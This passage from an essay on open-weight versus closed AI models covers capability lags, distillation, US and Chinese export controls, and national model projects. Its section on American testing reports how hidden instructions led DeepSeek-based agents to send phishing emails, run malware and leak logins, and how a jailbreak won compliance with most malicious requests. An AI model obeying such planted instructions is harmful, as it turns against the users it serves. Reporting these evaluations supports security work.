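These estimates are probably low, because developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with secret questions. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). So LeCun's reading of R1 was premature, because open models have kept up with proprietary ones but have not passed them.

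The size of a lead in capability also depends on how fast the leader is improving, so a lag in months is not enough to measure it. If the leader's capability doubles every $D$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{L/D}$. Take capability to mean the length of task a model can complete, and suppose that the best open model manages four hours and trails by four months. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, it is $2^{4/4} = 2$ times ahead and manages eight hours. If it doubles every two months, the leader is $2^{4/2} = 4$ times ahead and manages sixteen hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which puts them 1.74 times ahead.

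This matters because the leaders may be speeding up. In its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", published in November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the difference. Doubling the pace is the step from the first case to the second, so even if open developers sped up just as much and held the lag at four months, the lead would grow from twofold to fourfold. If they did not speed up, the lag would grow too.

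As evidence on the other side, Mozilla estimates that open models are doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. But comparisons of open and closed models generally use released models, and the leading labs have stronger unreleased ones. METR, by contrast, saw Anthropic's internal data.

How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. The ratio matters most to Amodei because he worries about military superiority. A firm that wants its invoices processed only needs a model that is good enough, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open models have only recently become good enough for economically valuable work. They say that nobody did such work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

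### What American testers found

The main official test of DeepSeek came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In autumn 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on most of them, particularly in software engineering and cyber tasks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job for its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with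 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that, when asked politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese state narratives four times as often as the American models did.

CAISI has an interest in the results. The Action Plan had directed it to look for the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI ran no matching test for American official narratives, so the political result shows that DeepSeek's models lean towards Beijing's line, as Chinese law more or less requires, but not that the American models are neutral. The security figures are harder to dismiss because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, although DeepSeek has since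 replaced the models that CAISI tested.

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to remove such behaviour from R1 by fine-tuning. It identified about 300 topics that China censors, trained the model further on tens of thousands of prompts about them, and released the result as R1 1776. In Perplexity's own tests, the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as before. Later that year Can Rager and colleagues examined a smaller version in "Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models". It stayed uncensored at full precision, but refusals that matched the party line came back when they ran a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to take up less memory. Perplexity seems to have suppressed the behaviour without fully erasing it, and people with weak hardware are the most likely to use compressed copies. Still, outsiders could not attempt such retraining on a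 closed model.

Fine-tuning also removes safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee says this takes a few thousand dollars of computing power. That mattered less while open models were bad at hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly found Kimi K3 well below other frontier models at cyber tasks, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. By September, according to the House committee, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also point to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is the kind of misuse Amodei had warned about, though one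 case does not show that attackers are gaining on defenders.

### The distillation dispute

American companies say that much of the Chinese progress is copied. To distil a closed model, a developer must send it huge numbers of prompts and record the answers and any visible reasoning. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

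After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that Chinese companies had done so and argued that developers in both countries distil. The second point is true. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western labs using Chinese models as teachers and gives Thinking Machines' model Inkling as its example. DeepSeek's licence allows distillation, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

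Anthropic can count suspicious requests in its logs, but it can't tell from the count how much a rival's model gained from them. DeepSeek has published much original work on efficient training, which no one could obtain by questioning Claude. But a steady lag of a few months fits what Amodei expects from distillation. If distillation is the main source of progress, the open models are not an independent alternative to the American companies. Their progress would slow whenever those companies stopped spending or managed to block distillation, and LeCun's open platform would need some other way to reach the frontier.

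Anthropic's new restrictions are a rough test of this question. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories to extract reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and, by its own estimate, cut the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If the Chinese labs depend heavily on Claude, their lag should grow during 2027, unless they switch to a less protected American model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag came too soon after the change to be much evidence either way.

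### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving a 2025 idea to put Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List. That would in effect have cut off American users without a licence from the labs' models. Another idea from 2025 was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

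Smaller companies objected the loudest. Nearly 200 start-ups told the administration that they could not afford frontier prices, and one of their founders predicted to CEPA, a Washington think tank, that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". The industry letter and Amodei's post opposing a ban also date from late July.

No general ban had followed by early December. In August the White House settled a framework for testing new models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly leaves open models alone after release. In mid-October Zhou found that the government had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, and Americans kept downloading its models. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted on chips with a new rule that blocks Chinese AI companies from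 using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule. Washington has so far preferred Amodei's response to the others proposed.

Congress is working on narrower bans. A House bill from October would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon. Four days after the chip rule, the House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals. None of them would stop a private company with no government business from using Chinese models. Companies that sell to the government would have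 to know what their software contains, which may be difficult. The Senate draft covers any model substantially derived from a listed one, and Alibaba says Qwen alone has more than 300,000 derivatives.

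## Whether open models gave non-Americans more autonomy in practice

Advocates say open weights give non-Americans autonomy, or sovereignty. A foreign hospital, company or ministry that downloads a model might gain four things: access that nobody can cut off, the ability to keep its data on its own premises, the ability to alter the model, and a say in how future models are built. It can gain some of these without the others. Llama's users, for instance, never had a say in how the next version was built.

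### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless the company obtained a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable is Mythos with safeguards against uses such as hacking, and officials had learned of a way around them. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

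Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre, 2026), after foreign customers had lost the two models for 18 days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that these customers kept the rest of the Claude range, including Opus 4.8. They could also still use rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open models were then roughly four months behind the frontier, so a firm in Nairobi that fell back on Opus 4.8 probably still had a stronger model than any it could have downloaded. The practical damage was limited, but the lack of warning was more worrying because a later order could cover every American model.

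American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter surprised lawyers because it treated remote use of software as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented. Lifting the order did not settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

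Allies had reason to feel badly treated. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order made no exception for Britain. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* says institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained early access to Mythos to look for security flaws. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, and LeCun publicly objected to it.

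It is much less clear that customers moved to open models. The same Executive Brief headline reports a 30 per cent surge in open source in Hong Kong, but this may refer to share prices, since Zhipu and MiniMax are both listed there. Chinese models had a far larger share of OpenRouter's traffic by November than a year earlier, but much of that increase could be due to Kimi K3, which came out in between at a low price. Someone with OpenRouter's logs could investigate this by comparing foreign and American accounts in the weeks around 12 June, since both groups lost Fable but foreigners had more reason to fear a repeat.

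### China's draft of 16 October

Four months later it was Beijing's turn. Announcement No. 48 (2026), from China's commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Rong (2026), in *China's “AI ban” shakes the world*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the tests for large models. A model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of these:

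- training took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The computing threshold is high. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, used 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 3 per cent of the limit. The ranking test is easier to meet. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, below the size limit, but Rong puts it in the top ten. Any Chinese model good enough to compete with the American leaders would probably be restricted on rank alone. LeCun's argument depends on open models of that quality.

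Technology already public through open release or academic papers is exempt, so V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max remain free to use. Companies may also keep serving foreigners through APIs, apps and websites, even with restricted models, according to Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation (Xie and Huang, 2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

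The two governments therefore reached for opposite ends of the business:

| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners' hosted access | Barred for two models | Exempt |
| Weights already published | Not covered | Exempt |
| New open releases | Not covered | Licence needed for restricted models, with automatic approval promised |

One part of the Chinese policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership, license the technology for use abroad or give a foreign owner control of it. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a contract with one customer better than open model weights, which anyone can download.

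Sources disagree about how easily new open releases would clear China's export controls. The ministry promised automatic licences that would let companies export practically as soon as they file the paperwork, and Caixin's report on the 40 technologies (2026) also describes automatic licensing for future open releases. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that companies could carry on "as usual". Catherine Thorbecke, however, argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it could stop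 them.

Both readings can be right. Six days is quick, and the ministry appeared to want releases to continue. But officials who grant licences automatically this year could start scrutinising applications next year. In August, Webster (2026) had pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could already stop releases and had evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thought a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change that judgement. Comments closed on 15 November, but no final list had appeared by early December, so the registration rule still applied.

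### Old copies and new models

Neither measure affected copies that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. However, a government can still hold back the next model.

The value of an old downloaded model depends on how fast other models improve. If the supply of open models stopped and a user kept the same copy for a year, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months would grow to 16.4. With closed models doubling every 5.5 months, the leaders would then be $2^{16.4/5.5} \approx 8$ times ahead. That gap would hardly matter to an office that sorts letters, but a bank would be in trouble if its attackers had newer models.

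Cutting foreigners off from new open models would take several governments acting at about the same time. If Beijing stopped Moonshot and DeepSeek from releasing theirs, foreigners could still download the latest from Meta and Amazon. A user's security therefore depends more on the number of independent publishers than on any one government's promise. In late 2026, nearly all the strongest open models come from two countries.

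### What it takes to run a copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre accelerator, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need five chips. A server usually has eight, with about 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 900 gigabytes for the data the model stores for each user's conversation. Such a server costs very roughly half a million dollars. On older H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, the weights would need 18 chips, or three servers.

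| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | B300 chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5 |

A ministry or a large hospital group could afford one server, but it would serve a limited number of people at once. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A national service would need many times more hardware.

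Nvidia, in California, designs the B300, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and most of its memory comes from South Korea. The US government decides who may buy it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that November's American chip rule closed off remote use by Chinese companies and added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where officials see a high risk that chips will end up in China. A company in one of those countries could download Kimi K3 without permission, then have to wait for US approval before buying the server to run it. Huawei sells an alternative, but buying from Huawei means depending on China for the chips as well as the model. A company can keep using servers it already owns, as it can a model it has downloaded, but it needs a willing supplier to add more.

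Whether data stays at home also depends on hardware. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. Fable's customers, by contrast, had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. An organisation that runs open weights on a rented foreign cloud keeps its data from the model's developer, but the cloud company is still subject to its own country's laws.

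### National models on borrowed foundations

The ability to alter a model has the best record of the four. Poland's digital ministry released PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models, in February 2025. A consortium of Polish universities and institutes had further trained Llama and Mistral models on Polish texts, including official documents, with public administration as a main use. No Polish institution had to pay for a base model. But under Meta's European terms, the consortium could not lawfully build on Llama 4.

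Nigeria's government did something similar on a smaller scale with N-ATLaS, which adapts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on Qwen to cover 31 Ugandan languages. Closed companies had little commercial reason to do this work, but people who speak the languages could do it themselves once they had the weights.

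Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT in February 2026, after leading institutions from more than a dozen countries in building it. Aldo Valle, then Chile's science minister, argued that Latin America could not remain a passive recipient of other people's systems. The project reportedly cost about $550,000, which is very little in this field. The team could build the model for that amount because it started from Llama 3.1 and rented computing power from Amazon. The region got a model that covers Latin America in more depth, but it was built on an American model and runs in an American cloud.

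AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has shown that developers who build on other organisations' open models can at least switch between them. It built earlier versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Llama and Google's Gemma, then used Qwen for a version in November 2025. It can reuse the texts and tests it has collected with each new base model, but it has to repeat the training.

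South Korea set a stricter standard. Its government is paying for national models that Korean teams train from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the competition because Naver's model used a component from Qwen to process images. Switzerland's public universities also trained their model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in September 2025 with its training data and code documented. Training from scratch gives a country real influence over how its model is made, but it costs far more than fine-tuning. Apertus, at 70 billion weights, was never a rival to the leading models, and LeCun's complaint that national models are good but not great applies to it.

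### One dependency for another

Hardly any country can afford to train an excellent AI model, so most will only ever hold weights that somebody else gave away. For those countries, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is right in practice that AI sovereignty requires open source. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a country that could afford to train its own model could keep the weights to itself. Relying on open weights also leaves countries slightly dependent on the United States, since most of the world downloads them from Hugging Face, which is based in New York and subject to American law, though copies are also available on other sites.

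Critics answer that a country that replaces American APIs with Chinese weights has exchanged one dependency for another. Thorbecke writes of China getting the world hooked on cheap models, and thinks a cut-off would hurt the foreign start-ups and research institutions that use them even more than it would hurt the Chinese industry. The draft rules lend her some support. They would ease technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, for capacity-building and shared technology. A government in Africa or Latin America might reasonably see this as help, but the generous terms would depend partly on its membership in that organization.

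Still, a customer of a closed American model can lose access in an evening, as happened in June, while a user of Chinese weights can lose only future versions and would have months or years to find a replacement. The critics' comparison is more accurate for people who use DeepSeek through its app.

The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in her 2020 essay "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" that AI imported from the West suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on Western software and infrastructure. Fine-tuning answers part of this objection, because Nigerians and Ugandans can now shape the product. It doesn't reduce the reliance on foreign infrastructure, and her argument would apply equally to non-Western suppliers.

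Mistral offers Europeans a third source of open models. The Next Web reported the Paris company's newest large release in October 2026, in "Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model". At 4 bits the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits easily on one eight-chip server. The attraction for a European ministry is mostly legal and political. Mistral is subject to French and EU law, and neither Washington nor Beijing can order it to withhold its next release as directly as they could order Meta or Moonshot. But Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips, like nearly everyone else. It has also kept some important models closed, including its first Large model in 2024, so European users have no guarantee that it would release the weights of a Large 5.

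Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, think almost no country can achieve full independence, because AI needs chips, energy, data and skilled people as well as models. They recommend managed interdependence, in which a country chooses what to control and relies on a range of suppliers for the rest. Open weights are better suited to this aim than to full independence. A health ministry could keep patient records and a tested copy of a model on its own server, store its fine-tuning data in a form that works with several base models, and use a closed American model for tasks where it could tolerate suddenly losing access. It could also practice switching base models and time how long the switch takes.

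None of this gives the ministry a say in what Moonshot, Meta or Mistral trains next. Project Tapestry is meant to provide one, but it has yet to produce a base model. For now, countries that want to influence future models have to fund the training themselves, as South Korea and Switzerland do.
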